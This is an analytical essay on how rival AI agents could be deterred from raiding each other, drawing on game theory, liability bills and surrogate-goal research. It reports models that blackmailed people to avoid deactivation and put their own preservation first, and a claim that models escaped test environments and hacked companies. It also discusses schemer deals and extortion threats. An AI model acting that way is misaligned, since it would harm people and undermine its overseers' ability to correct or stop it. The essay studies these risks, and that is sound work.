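Alder and Birch could each hand over something valuable as security for a promise not to attack, instead of threatening each other's principals. Schelling described the hostage as a way to make promises believable when nobody can enforce them. In one of his examples, a kidnapper would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim can reassure him by giving him evidence of some shameful act, which the kidnapper will reveal if the victim talks. Schelling also observed that a company benefits from its "right" to be sued, because otherwise nobody would lend to it or sign a contract with it. An AI agent that no court can sue lacks this way of making a promise, unless a principal stands behind it.

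The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to trade in *Credible Commitments* (1983). He distinguished credible threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage, from credible commitments, which both sides make to protect a relationship. A supplier may hesitate to build equipment that is useful to only one customer, because that customer could cancel the order. If the customer puts up a bond equal to what the supplier would lose, the customer will cancel only when cancelling is worth at least that much.

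*Commitments by Hostage Posting* surveys research on voluntary bonds using the Trust Game, in which one player decides whether to trust another who could profit by betraying that trust. A bond makes betrayal less profitable, and it can also compensate the victim and show that the person who posted it is unlikely to cheat.

In the earlier example, Alder found a raid $1 million more attractive than restraint. If Alder deposits $2 million with an arbiter who has a 60% chance of proving a raid and will confiscate the deposit after doing so, raiding adds $1.2 million to Alder's expected loss, which is enough to deter it. Mistaken confiscations weaken the deterrent, just as unprovoked retaliation does. If the arbiter would also take the money 20% of the time when Alder had done nothing, the deposit would have to exceed $2.5 million to deter the raid.

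The holder of a hostage may prefer to keep it. Williamson remarked that a king who loves his two daughters equally should offer the ugly one as a hostage, because her captors will be less tempted to keep her. By this logic, Alder should offer something that matters to Alder but is useless to Birch. If Alder's deposit went to charity after a raid, Birch would have no reason to invent a raid, though it would not be compensated for a real one.

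Copies of Alder would make poor hostages. Losing one copy out of forty would do Alder little harm, and Birch could study the copy for weaknesses or retrain it. Encrypted business records would have a similar flaw, because Alder might have secretly kept a duplicate. AI agents exchanging hostages would have to use things that neither can copy, such as money held by a third party, specialised hardware in the other's buildings, or a trading licence that an arbiter can suspend.

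Mutual dependence can also serve as security. Williamson thought some rival oil companies supplied each other in different regions partly for this reason. Alder and Birch could agree to carry each other's cargo on routes where only one of them has ships. Each would lose that service if it attacked, and neither would have to hand over anything in advance.

### Who would pay for Alder's raid?

Liability gives Birch's principal a threat that a court can carry out. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules, but that experts doubt existing US law covers rogue agents. One difficulty is that hacking statutes usually require intent. The shipping group's liability would be fairly clear if it ordered the raid, but if Alder came up with the raid on its own, a court might struggle to find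 anyone who intended it.

The SAFE AI Act addresses this gap most directly. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents it as a federal minimum, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Jacobs justified it partly by saying that companies' models had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It had one Republican backer in early December 2026, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

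Under such a law, Birch's principal could presumably claim against the company that built Alder's model, even if neither that company nor the shipping group wanted the raid. The developer can change how the model behaves, but it may know little about what the group asks Alder to do. Other proposals would therefore also cover the organisation using the agent. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents. Its supporters make an explicit deterrence argument, that liability would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Hawley's position puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party,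 according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

The proposals also differ on whether a careful company should pay. Hawley's earlier AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposes the bill as harmful to the economy. A developer that had taken reasonable care could escape such a claim. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic technology risks, proposes strict liability for catastrophic harm in a model state bill. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or an absence of human control, so a company could not escape liability by ignoring what its system did. The bill would also void contracts that shift the cost from the developer to others. However, a theft of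 freight contracts would fall far short of the catastrophic harm the bill covers.

An Illinois proposal would instead protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published safety and transparency reports. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the threshold would be 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The laws on advanced AI that California, New York and Illinois have enacted focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

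The position of hosts is less clear. The AI LEAD Act text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a deployer as someone who uses or operates an AI system, for itself or for a third party. A cloud company that only rents Alder a server might not qualify. One model is the European rule that a hosting company can avoid liability for illegal content by acting promptly once it knows about it. Applied to AI agents, that rule would give a host a reason to investigate Birch's complaint without making it responsible for every tenant.

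Europe's new product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, cover software, including AI. But they compensate individuals, not companies, so Birch's principal could not use them to claim for lost contracts.

Even a clear law would deter only to a limited extent. If the shipping group put Alder in a subsidiary worth $1 million, a $13 million penalty would cost the group only $1 million unless a court could reach the parent company. Compulsory insurance would help. So would joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any responsible party. The Institute for Law & AI recommends such liability to Congress. A victim would still have to identify Alder as the attacker and find a court with power over its owner.

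### Moving the threat onto people

These routes raise a moral objection. The better Alder's copies protect it, the more reason Birch has to threaten the people around it. Alder's engineers, its owner's sailors and their families may have had no say in the raid and no power to prevent it. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 forbids collective penalties and hostage-taking in war, so the most literal versions of these threats would be crimes. Cold War deterrence also protected weapons while leaving people exposed, but the governments whose people were threatened at least controlled the weapons.

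The reply is that liability and loss of access need not involve violence. A court can hear evidence, limit the penalty to the harm, and let the accused defend itself. Liability can also compensate the victim, which a threat against somebody's family does not do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) treats relief for victims as a separate aim of AI liability, alongside deterrence and using markets to govern risk.

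This reply is convincing for two freight companies that obey the same laws. It is weaker for rival states, which may recognise no common court, and for any agent whose owner cannot control it. Financial penalties can also hurt people who did nothing wrong, for instance if the shipping group cuts jobs to pay a judgment. But a company that can expect compensation from a court has less reason to threaten anyone's staff, so workable liability law is valuable even if it deters only some raids.

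## Can threats be aimed at an AI system's goals?

A court can fine the shipping group for a raid, but the fine influences Alder only if Alder's goal gives some weight to the group's money. Likewise, a threat of deletion influences Alder only if deletion matters to its goal. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) lists self-preservation among the subgoals that AI systems are likely to adopt, because most goals are easier to reach for an agent that still exists. On this account, survival is only a means to the agent's goal. If Alder wants to deliver freight, Birch can threaten the freight, and Alder's forty copies do not protect cargo waiting on a quay.

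### Four kinds of agent

| What the agent wants | What an opponent could threaten | Does indestructibility matter? |
|---|---|---|
| To finish a bounded task | Delay past the deadline, or undoing the result | Little, because an outage can be as bad as deletion |
| As much as possible of something in the world | Stocks, supplies and future output | Partly, because it removes only the largest loss |
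| Its principal to do well | The principal's people, money and plans | Hardly at all |
| Its rival to do badly | Its means of hurting the rival | A great deal, because few other threats work |

Suppose Alder's only task is to get 10,000 containers to Rotterdam by 31 March. On 20 March, a two-week outage would be as bad for it as deletion, because either would make it miss the deadline. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes an AI system that would not exchange a guaranteed reward for anything with more than a 1% chance of leaving it with none. If Alder were like this and on schedule, even a small risk of retaliation would deter it. But if it were about to miss the deadline anyway, retaliation would not deter it, because it could not make the outcome any worse for Alder.

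An agent that wants to move as much freight as possible always has something to lose. If it were deleted, it would lose all the freight it might have moved later, unless another agent would have moved that freight anyway. Birch can't delete Alder, but it can still impound Alder's cargo or withhold something Alder needs. Thompson considers an AI system that wants zinc for making paperclips and is too strong for people to punish. The system still can't steal zinc that nobody has produced, so if people threaten to produce only enough to live on, a patient system does better by paying them in advance. Similarly, Birch could refuse to carry Alder's cargo on routes where only Birch has ships.

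If Alder cares about its principal, the shipping group, threats against the group may influence Alder, however many copies it has. Current models may not care enough for such threats to work. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, tested three models from 2025 in a scenario where models had blackmailed people to avoid deactivation. Harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the stated chance of an audit rose. Warning the models that their engineering team would be laid off, or that other copies would be deactivated, had no consistent effect. The models generally acknowledged these consequences but put their own preservation first.

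An agent that wants its rival to do badly is the hardest to deter. In the earlier example, a 50% chance of losing $12 million deterred Alder from a raid with an expected gain of $5 million. Suppose Alder also values every dollar Birch loses at 50 cents. If a successful raid costs Birch $10 million, Alder's expected gain rises to $8 million, and the same threat no longer deters it. Any money Birch spends on retaliation would also please Alder.

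If Alder wanted nothing except Birch's failure, Birch could threaten to disable Alder's servers but would have no reason to offer to spare them, since that would only leave Alder free to hurt Birch later. Birch would have to rely on defence. *Making deals with early schemers*, a proposal to pay AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals to cooperate, guesses that most AI values will be unrelated to human values rather than opposed to them. That is some reassurance for people, but less for Birch, because a company might train an agent specifically to beat a competitor.

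### Creating something the agent regards as bad

Birch can destroy only what Alder has achieved or could still achieve. But if Alder regards something as bad, Birch can threaten to create more of it, and Alder's possible loss then has no natural limit.

Suppose the shipping group tells Alder to count every tonne of carbon dioxide emitted anywhere as a $200 loss, and Birch can emit a tonne for $50 by burning cheap coal. Birch could then spend $3 million to impose what Alder would regard as a $12 million loss, or $30 million to impose a $120 million loss, even if everything Alder owned were worth far less. Only Birch's budget limits the loss, and Alder's copies offer no protection against it.

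Such threats particularly worry writers on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. If an AI system cares about people, the most effective threat against it might be to make them suffer. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of an AI system that learns human preferences and then faces threats to violate them as severely as possible, for instance by killing people.

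Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes the related argument that an AI system with a complete description of human values could also identify the worst possible outcome, which an extortionist could then threaten to bring about. Yudkowsky therefore recommends that early systems contain no description of outcomes worse than death. The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes limiting how negatively a system can rate any outcome.

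Extortion through mass suffering may be unlikely because ordinary threats would often require fewer resources and be easier to believe. Even a small chance of it is a concern because the harm could be so large.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Carrying out a threat after the target has refused usually leaves the threatener worse off. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice can pay $500 to press a button that destroys $10,000 of Bob's money. She demands $1,000 not to press it. If Bob refuses, pressing the button would lose Alice $500 and gain her nothing, so Bob may doubt that she will do it.

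Bob would doubt Alice's threat more if he had a button that destroyed $2,000 of her money and cost him $1,000. If he were certain to press it in reply, carrying out the threat would cost Alice $2,500 instead of $500.

Retaliation has the same problem, because wiping Alder's servers after a raid does not give Birch its contracts back. A threat to punish is more credible when the punishment recovers the loss. In Thompson's basic model, where people are strong enough to impose sanctions, punishing the AI system includes taking back the zinc it stole. People punish only if that leaves them better off than accepting the theft. The system buys the zinc if it expects to be punished and steals it if it knows that punishing it would leave people worse off.

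Birch could also make its threats more believable by carrying out part of them or by building a reputation for following through. Some evidence comes from simulated nuclear crises between language models, in which *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27%.

GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to back them up, while Claude made 34 and matched its actions to its words more closely. Their threats succeeded at nearly the same rate, 27% and 29%, although the models considered each other's past behaviour when judging whether a threat was credible. The rates do not show how often opponents would have de-escalated without a threat, so it is hard to say how much the threats achieved.

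### Refusing to give in

If Alder never gives in to threats and Birch can foresee this, Birch gains nothing by threatening Alder. Alder then loses nothing by having this policy, because it never has to suffer the consequences of refusing.

*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* discusses a less rigid policy, under which the target sometimes gives in, but just rarely enough to make threats unprofitable. Suppose Alice threatens Bob, and she gains $1,000 if he pays but loses $500 if he refuses and she carries out the threat. If Bob gives in 30% of the time, Alice loses an average of $50 per threat. She profits only if he gives in more than a third of the time.

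Bob also has to distinguish threats from warnings about what somebody would do anyway. A bank repossesses a house after missed payments to recover its money, so a homeowner who ignores the bank's letters on principle will probably lose the house.

The policy is harder to defend if the threatener has committed first. Suppose Alice has connected her button to a machine that will press it at noon unless Bob pays, and she cannot switch the machine off. Refusing can no longer stop the button from being pressed, and it costs Bob $10,000 instead of $1,000. Defenders of the policy reply that Alice built the machine only because she expected people like Bob to pay, and that she would not have built it if Bob were known to refuse even then.

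A critic in the same discussion objected that both sides can reason this way. Bob wants to ignore threats so that Alice stops making them, and Alice wants to ignore refusals so that Bob stops refusing. If both commit, Bob loses his money and Alice pays $500 for nothing. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, even agents that could read each other's source code would have no obvious solution, and each might race to commit first.

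If Alder ignored every threat, it would also ignore Birch's warning of retaliation for a raid. Alder could refuse extortion but heed warnings of retaliation, since most agents benefit when harmful acts have consequences. In practice the two may be hard to tell apart. Birch might freeze an account to punish Alder for stealing a bid, while Alder believes it won the contract fairly and sees the freeze as extortion.

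### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to let threats work but make them harmless. An agent with a surrogate goal cares about something its owner does not mind losing, in the hope that opponents will threaten that instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published the first post about it in 2017. Safe Pareto improvements are a more general version of the idea. In Baumann's example, Alice wants to survive but decides to care even more about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist would then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her.

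Suppose Birch tells Alder to withdraw from an auction for a contract worth $1 million to either of them. If Alder refuses, Birch threatens to spend $100,000 on advertisements that would cost the shipping group $3 million in lost business. Alder gives in 60% of the time, and Birch always carries out the threat when Alder refuses. The group therefore loses $1.8 million on average, including the value of the contract when Alder withdraws.

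Now suppose the group makes Alder care just as much about Birch burning $100,000 as about the advertisements. If Birch threatens to burn the money, Alder still gives in 60% of the time, and Birch still gains $560,000 on average. But when Alder refuses, the group loses nothing. Its average loss falls to $600,000, all of it from giving up the contract.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) tested whether language models could adopt this goal. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and compared how often a model gave in to each. Without special instructions, even strong models were often about as likely to give in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on pineapple pizzas, as to ordinary ones, so the researchers had to correct this before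 they could test anything else.

Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly, but a procedure with three separate prompts worked much better. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote the threat as an ordinary one, and then answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. Further training on examples worked about as well as the three prompts but had more side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, the training changed the model's choices by about 9 percentage points, compared with at most 1 to 5 points for the three prompts.

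The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well do better. More importantly, the test had no real opponent, so it does not show that a threatener would switch to the harmless threat.

Birch might not switch, for several reasons. If Alder cares equally about both threats, Birch has no reason to prefer burning money, and it might threaten both at once. Birch may also know that advertisements cost it less than Alder realises. Alder could encourage the switch by giving in slightly more often when Birch threatens to burn money, but that would make extortion more profitable.

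Birch also has to believe that Alder has the extra goal. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that observers usually learn what an agent values by watching what it does. Ideally, Alder would spend no effort preventing people from burning money unless someone was threatening Alder, but then Birch would see no sign that Alder cared about it. Letting Birch inspect Alder's goals directly might solve this.

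Alder might also want to remove the surrogate goal, because it gives opponents something to threaten. Yudkowsky thought this would defeat a similar scheme of his own. Baumann is more optimistic because an agent might commit itself to keeping the goal, though he admits it is unclear how.

A surrogate goal could also preserve deterrence between Alder and Birch without most of the damage, if Birch responded to raids by burning its own money. But the shipping group would then lose nothing when Birch punished Alder, so it would have less reason to supervise Alder.

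### Should people threaten AI systems at all?

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Carlsmith says he thinks people should be very wary of aiming threats at an AI system's goals. He defines a threat as an action that people would take mainly because the AI system does not want it. Retraining a model that misbehaves need not be a threat in this sense, because people have other reasons to do it.

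Carlsmith's moral objection is that people are creating systems whose interests may matter, and may be giving them no fair way to refuse to take part. He argues that any punishment should at least be humane and proportionate, as it should be for people. His practical objection is that a threat commits a powerful agent to making things worse for another even when doing so no longer serves any purpose. He thinks a future full of such threats could be the worst outcome of all, and he does not want people to be the ones who start making them.

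A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* took the opposite view, arguing that people should commit to making a failed attempt to turn against them as bad as possible for the AI system. In the commenter's example, the system could make 100 paperclips by successfully turning against people, or 10 by cooperating. One person replied that making such a threat would be immoral and an extremely bad idea. Another agreed, and added that the system could reasonably refuse to be influenced by such threats.

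Judging by these numbers, the threat would often be unnecessary. If the system has a 5% chance of success and gets nothing if it fails, turning against people is worth 5 paperclips on average, so it does better by cooperating. At a 20% chance, the attempt is worth 20. People could then deter it by making failure worse than losing 12.5 paperclips, or by raising the reward for cooperating above 20.

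Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports the argument that AI systems should be offered rewards because a system with no cooperative options has only uncooperative ones left. The main objection is that the system might take the reward and turn against people later. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word because nobody could punish it for breaking a deal. But threats would not work either if nobody could punish it.

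Carlsmith's objections apply less to some penalties than to others. Thompson's examples of sanctions include fines, limits on electricity and computing power, and confiscation of a bond the system had posted. Damages won in court also repay the victim, whereas burning coal to punish Alder would compensate nobody and the pollution would harm people who had no part in the dispute.

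## How much can punishment deter in a contest that never ends?

Alder can survive a fine, a frozen account or the loss of a data centre. But neither agent can remove the other, so they will keep facing each other, and Birch can threaten a long series of small losses instead of one large one. Game theorists model this as an infinitely repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice in every period and no period is the last.

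### Adding up small losses

Suppose Alder earns *s* in every week of peace. If it raids Birch, it earns an extra *g* that week, but Birch punishes it from then on, and Alder earns only its minimax payoff *v* in each later week. This is the lowest payoff Birch can force on Alder when Alder defends itself as well as it can. Alder's discount factor *δ* is now per week.

Permanent peace is worth

*s + δs + δ²s + … = s / (1 − δ)*

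A raid followed by permanent punishment is worth

*s + g + δv / (1 − δ)*

Alder does at least as well by keeping the peace if

*g ≤ δ(s − v) / (1 − δ)*

The right-hand side is the discounted sum of the weekly loss, *s − v*, over all future weeks. No punishment can impose a larger loss, because Alder can always secure *v* for itself.

Suppose peace is worth 10 a week and a raid gains 30. The table gives the lowest discount factor at which permanent punishment deters the raid. The last column shows how many weeks of punishment would be enough at a discount factor of 0.98.

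| Alder's weekly earnings under punishment (*v*) | Weekly loss | Discount factor needed | Weeks needed at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.88 | 9 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.97 | 47 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.997 | Even permanent punishment fails |

The first row describes an Alder that Birch can destroy or shut down for good. An indestructible Alder belongs in one of the lower rows, depending mostly on how quickly it can replace what it loses. Deterrence weakens as *v* rises, but it fails completely only as *v* approaches *s*. A raid that gave Alder a lasting advantage would have the same effect as a higher *v*. For instance, gaining an extra 3 a week that Birch could not take back would move Alder from the second row to the third.

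These discount factors are easier to meet than they look because they apply to a single week. An agent with a weekly factor of 0.97 values earnings a year away at only about a fifth of today's. A company that discounts the future by 10% a year has a weekly factor of about 0.998, which is high enough for every row. If Birch could see every raid and punish it indefinitely, a patient Alder would not raid, even if the punishment took only 1% of its income.

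The discount factor also depends on how likely the contest is to continue. If the shipping group had a 5% chance of retiring Alder each week, Alder's factor would fall from 0.998 to about 0.95, too low for the third row. An agent that expects to last has more future income to lose, so durability helps deterrence, even though it also limits what Birch can take in any one week.

A known end date weakens deterrence more than an uncertain one. In the last week Alder has nothing to lose by raiding, so Birch expects a raid whatever Birch does. Birch therefore gains nothing by holding back the week before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) show in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that cooperation can survive for most of a long but finite game if each player thinks there is a small chance that the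 other is "crazy" and will punish even when doing so hurts itself.

### Why would Birch bother to punish?

Punishment costs Birch money too, so Alder may doubt that Birch will go through with it. Fudenberg and Maskin write that "it must also be in the interest of the punishers to punish."

Threatening to punish anyone who fails to punish does not always work. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which the punisher loses 2 in every period of punishment, while the player being punished gets 0. The punisher will accept this loss only under threat of a longer punishment. Whoever carries out that longer punishment loses even more, and so must be threatened with a still longer one. Eventually the punishments would have to last so long that their later periods hardly matter to anyone who discounts the future.

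In their solution for two players, both sides fight for a set number of periods after an attack and then return to peace. If either side departs from the plan during the fighting, the count starts again.

Suppose each agent earns 4 a week when both fight and 6 if it only defends itself, and the discount factor is 0.95. Six weeks of fighting are then enough to deter the raid. Birch fights because it would gain 2 by sitting out the first week but lose about 4.4 by delaying the return to peace by a week. Alder also takes part in its own punishment, because fighting for six weeks is its quickest way back to earning 10 a week.

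This is the idea behind the folk theorem. If two players are patient enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs above their minimax payoffs can result from an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither player gains by changing only its own. Fudenberg and Maskin proved this for players who discount the future, using only threats that a player would want to carry out.

Under the theorem, an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes (Rasmusen, 1992), and peace is only one of them. If *v* is 6, Alder and Birch could earn 10 each by leaving each other alone. They could also fight every other week forever and average 7. Neither could escape this by refusing to fight, because the other would respond with a longer stretch of fighting. Or Birch could pay Alder 3 a week to be left alone, which would give Alder 13 and Birch 7. Patience therefore makes peace possible,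 but the two sides also need something else, such as an agreement or a habit, to settle on it.

Indestructibility does limit how bad the outcomes can get. If Birch can never hold Alder below 9, Alder cannot lose more than 1 a week on average in an endless conflict. Both agents may find that tolerable, which would also give them less reason to end the conflict.

With three or more rivals, there must usually be a way to reward the punishers without also rewarding the offender. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a three-player game in which everyone always gets the same payoff. Any two players can hold the third to zero, but they then get zero themselves, and no equilibrium of the repeated game gives anyone an average payoff below ¼, however patient the players are. Three AI agents that all depended on one power grid would have a similar problem if they could punish each other only by cutting the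 power.

### When a player can be ruined

In other repeated games, a player can drop out for good. *On Games of Survival* (1956) analyses two gamblers with limited money who play the same game repeatedly until one is ruined. In *Repeated two-player games with ruin*, Rubinstein and Rosenthal (1984) extended the study of ruin to two-player repeated games more generally.

The possibility of ruin makes the harshest penalty harsher, since Birch can reduce Alder's future earnings to zero. But it also lets Alder avoid the penalty by eliminating Birch first. Let *e* be the chance that a raid eliminates Birch, and *w* what Alder would earn each week with Birch gone. Peace then requires

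*g ≤ δ[s − ew − (1 − e)v] / (1 − δ)*

Suppose Birch destroys Alder whenever Birch survives a raid, so *v* is 0, and Alder would earn 20 a week without a competitor. If a raid has no chance of eliminating Birch, Alder needs a discount factor of 0.75 to hold back, as before. If the chance is 30%, Alder needs 0.88, the same as when Birch was certain to survive but could only hold Alder to 6 a week. At 45% Alder needs 0.97, and at 50% or more no discount factor is high enough to make Alder hold back.

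In this example, two indestructible agents that can hold each other to 6 are easier to deter than two mortal agents whose first strikes succeed more than 30% of the time, and harder to deter if those strikes succeed less often. Removing the threat of destruction therefore does not necessarily weaken deterrence, because it also removes the attacker's hope of escaping punishment. Nuclear forces that could survive a first strike were valuable because they kept *e* close to zero and left *v* terrible, whereas indestructibility provides only the first of these benefits.

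They get even that only if they know they cannot eliminate each other. Governments have often been wrong about this. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) lists invasions that leaders expected to be swift and decisive but that turned into years of attrition, including Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia in 1914 and Iraq's attack on Iran in 1980. If Alder wrongly believed it had found every copy of Birch, Birch could still use its hidden backups to retaliate, but they would not have deterred the raid.

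### Does safety from conquest mean less arming?

Rivals spend money on deterrence even when nobody attacks. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) models two states that decide how much to spend on arms and whether to go to war. Each needs enough arms to make attacking it unprofitable, but money spent on arms can't be spent on anything else. Bressler and his co-authors extend the model to cover what happens when war breaks out. In both versions the loser disappears, so the winner never has to arm against it again.

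That last feature can give states a reason to fight when staying armed in peacetime is expensive. Take two very patient states, each with an income of 100 a year, that equally split a disputed market worth 20 a year. The winner of a war would keep its own income, take the whole market and gain 50 a year from the loser's territory, but the war would cost it the equivalent of 10 a year. Winning is worth 160 a year and losing is worth nothing. If each state spends 10 a year on arms, peace is worth 100 a year, and war is better only for a state with more than a 62.5% chance of winning. If each spends 30, peace is worth 80, and war is as good as peace for a state with a 50% chance of winning.

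Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, likewise count avoiding future arming costs as a benefit of war. War doesn't bring this benefit when neither rival can be destroyed. Alder could beat Birch badly this year and still have to guard against it next year. Alder also doesn't need to spend anything to prevent its own elimination.

A side may still have to spend a great deal to prevent theft. Bressler and colleagues find that states do best when defence has a strong advantage, because a small arsenal then deters attack. They do worst when neither attack nor defence has a large advantage. Extra arms then improve a state's chances the most, so deterrence is expensive, and any wars are long and destructive. When attack has a strong advantage, war is likely but short.

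The model covers only wars that eliminate the loser, so applying its findings to raids is conjecture. Because neither Alder nor Birch can be destroyed, defence has the greatest possible advantage against conquest, but a raid on an account might succeed about half the time. If the findings do carry over, the agents could spend little on survival and heavily on firewalls and intrusion tools.

Japan's civil war of about 1467 to 1600 suggests that rivals may keep fighting even when conquest is hard. Hundreds of warlords took part, and Bressler and colleagues argue that the armies of the time could rarely conquer and hold large territories. The war ended when three successive leaders reorganised their armies, adopted new weapons and unified the country by force. Alder and Birch could not end their rivalry this way, but their owners could merge. A merger would correspond to what Bressler and colleagues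 consider the best way out for states, a voluntary federation that avoids both war and the cost of arming.

### Fighting over raids that never happened

Everything so far assumes that Birch knows when Alder has raided it. In practice, Birch may not be able to tell whether a server failed because of an attack or a faulty update.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied the same difficulty among companies in a cartel. Each member agrees to limit its output so that prices stay high. The members can see the market price but not one another's output, so a low price may mean that someone has cheated or only that demand is weak. In their model, when the price falls low enough, the companies start a price war of fixed length and then go back to cooperating. Price wars keep happening even though every company knows that nobody is cheating,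 because cheating would become profitable if the companies ignored low prices.

Suppose Birch detects 80% of Alder's raids but sometimes mistakes harmless failures for raids. After every alarm, real or false, the two agents fight for a fixed number of weeks and earn 6 a week each. In peace they again earn 10 a week each, a raid gains the raider 30, and the discount factor is 0.98.

| Chance of a false alarm in a peaceful week | Weeks of fighting needed after each alarm | Share of time spent fighting |
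|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 2% | 14 | 22% |
| 5% | 26 | 57% |
| 10% | Even permanent fighting fails | – |

Alder never raids Birch in the first three rows, because the threat works. But with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the agents still spend more than half their time fighting. False alarms start fights and also make each fight longer, since Alder has less to gain from behaving well if it will soon be fighting anyway.

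The lower the cost of fighting, the fewer false alarms deterrence can tolerate. Let *d* be the chance that Birch detects a raid and *f* the chance of a false alarm. Even for an extremely patient Alder, this kind of punishment works only if

*g < (s − v)(d − f) / f*

In the example, deterrence can survive a false-alarm rate of up to 20% if fighting reduces Alder's earnings to 0. The limit is about 9% if fighting leaves Alder with 6 and less than 3% if it leaves Alder with 9. Tiny losses could deter a patient agent if information were perfect, but patience no longer makes up for a small loss when there are false alarms. Indestructibility may therefore weaken deterrence most when false alarms occur.

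Fighting is a wasteful punishment because both sides lose. If Alder instead paid Birch compensation after each alarm, a false alarm would move money from one agent to the other without destroying any. That requires Alder to pay even for raids it knows it did not commit, because it expects that refusing would start a fight.

Payments can break down too, as *A dynamic theory of war and peace* (Yared, 2010) shows with a model of two countries. One demands concessions in every period and can go to war if it does not get them. The other is sometimes unable to concede, but its opponent cannot tell whether it is unable or unwilling. The aggressive country responds to the first failures by demanding more. After enough failures, the demands become so large that only the threat of war can enforce them, and the aggressive country has to fight when they are not met. Both countries know that the war is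 wasteful, but without it the weaker country would always claim that it could not concede.

Yared's historical example is the tribute that the Barbary States of North Africa demanded from the United States for the safe passage of its ships. The American government missed payments, partly because its budget was small and partly because Congress resisted. The demands grew, and the First Barbary War followed in 1801. It ended in 1805 with some of the debts forgiven. The Americans then missed more payments, and a second war in 1815 ended the tribute system.

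In the model, countries can go on alternating between war and peace only if they are patient, war does them great harm and concessions take little from them. Otherwise they end up in what Yared calls total war, meaning permanent fighting without negotiation, however mild or severe. This happens because a country that suffers little in war has little incentive to make concessions to avoid it. If Birch could live comfortably with Alder's raids, a system of payments between these indestructible rivals might likewise collapse into permanent raiding. But the result depends on one side being dissatisfied with peace from the start, which need not be true of two freight agents.

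### Hiding behind a likelier suspect

Birch may know that somebody has raided it without knowing who. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender with several possible attackers. The defender can see an attack where there was none, miss a real one, or blame the wrong attacker.

Defenders have reported attacks that weren't real, missed real ones, and blamed the wrong attacker. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database, which turned out to be a test that the party's Michigan branch had commissioned. Iranian engineers at Natanz blamed faulty parts and incompetence while the Stuxnet worm was damaging their centrifuges. In 1998, American investigators blamed Iraq for intrusions into military networks that three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel had carried out,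 and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate.

When a defender cannot tell its attackers apart, one attacker's behaviour can affect another's, even if the two are unconnected. Suppose a third agent, Cedar, also raids Birch, which cannot distinguish Cedar's raids from Alder's. If the two raid equally often, there is a 50% chance that Alder is responsible for any given raid. If Cedar starts raiding three times as often as Alder, that chance falls to 25%. If Birch retaliates only when it is at least 40% sure who is responsible, it will now leave Alder alone, so Alder has a reason to raid more. The increase is limited because Alder becomes a more likely suspect again as it raids more.

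Attackers can also encourage such mistakes. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence routed its attack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was a plausible culprit because of its earlier hacking. Wolitzky told MIT News that always retaliating against Russia and China would let North Korea and Iran attack with impunity.

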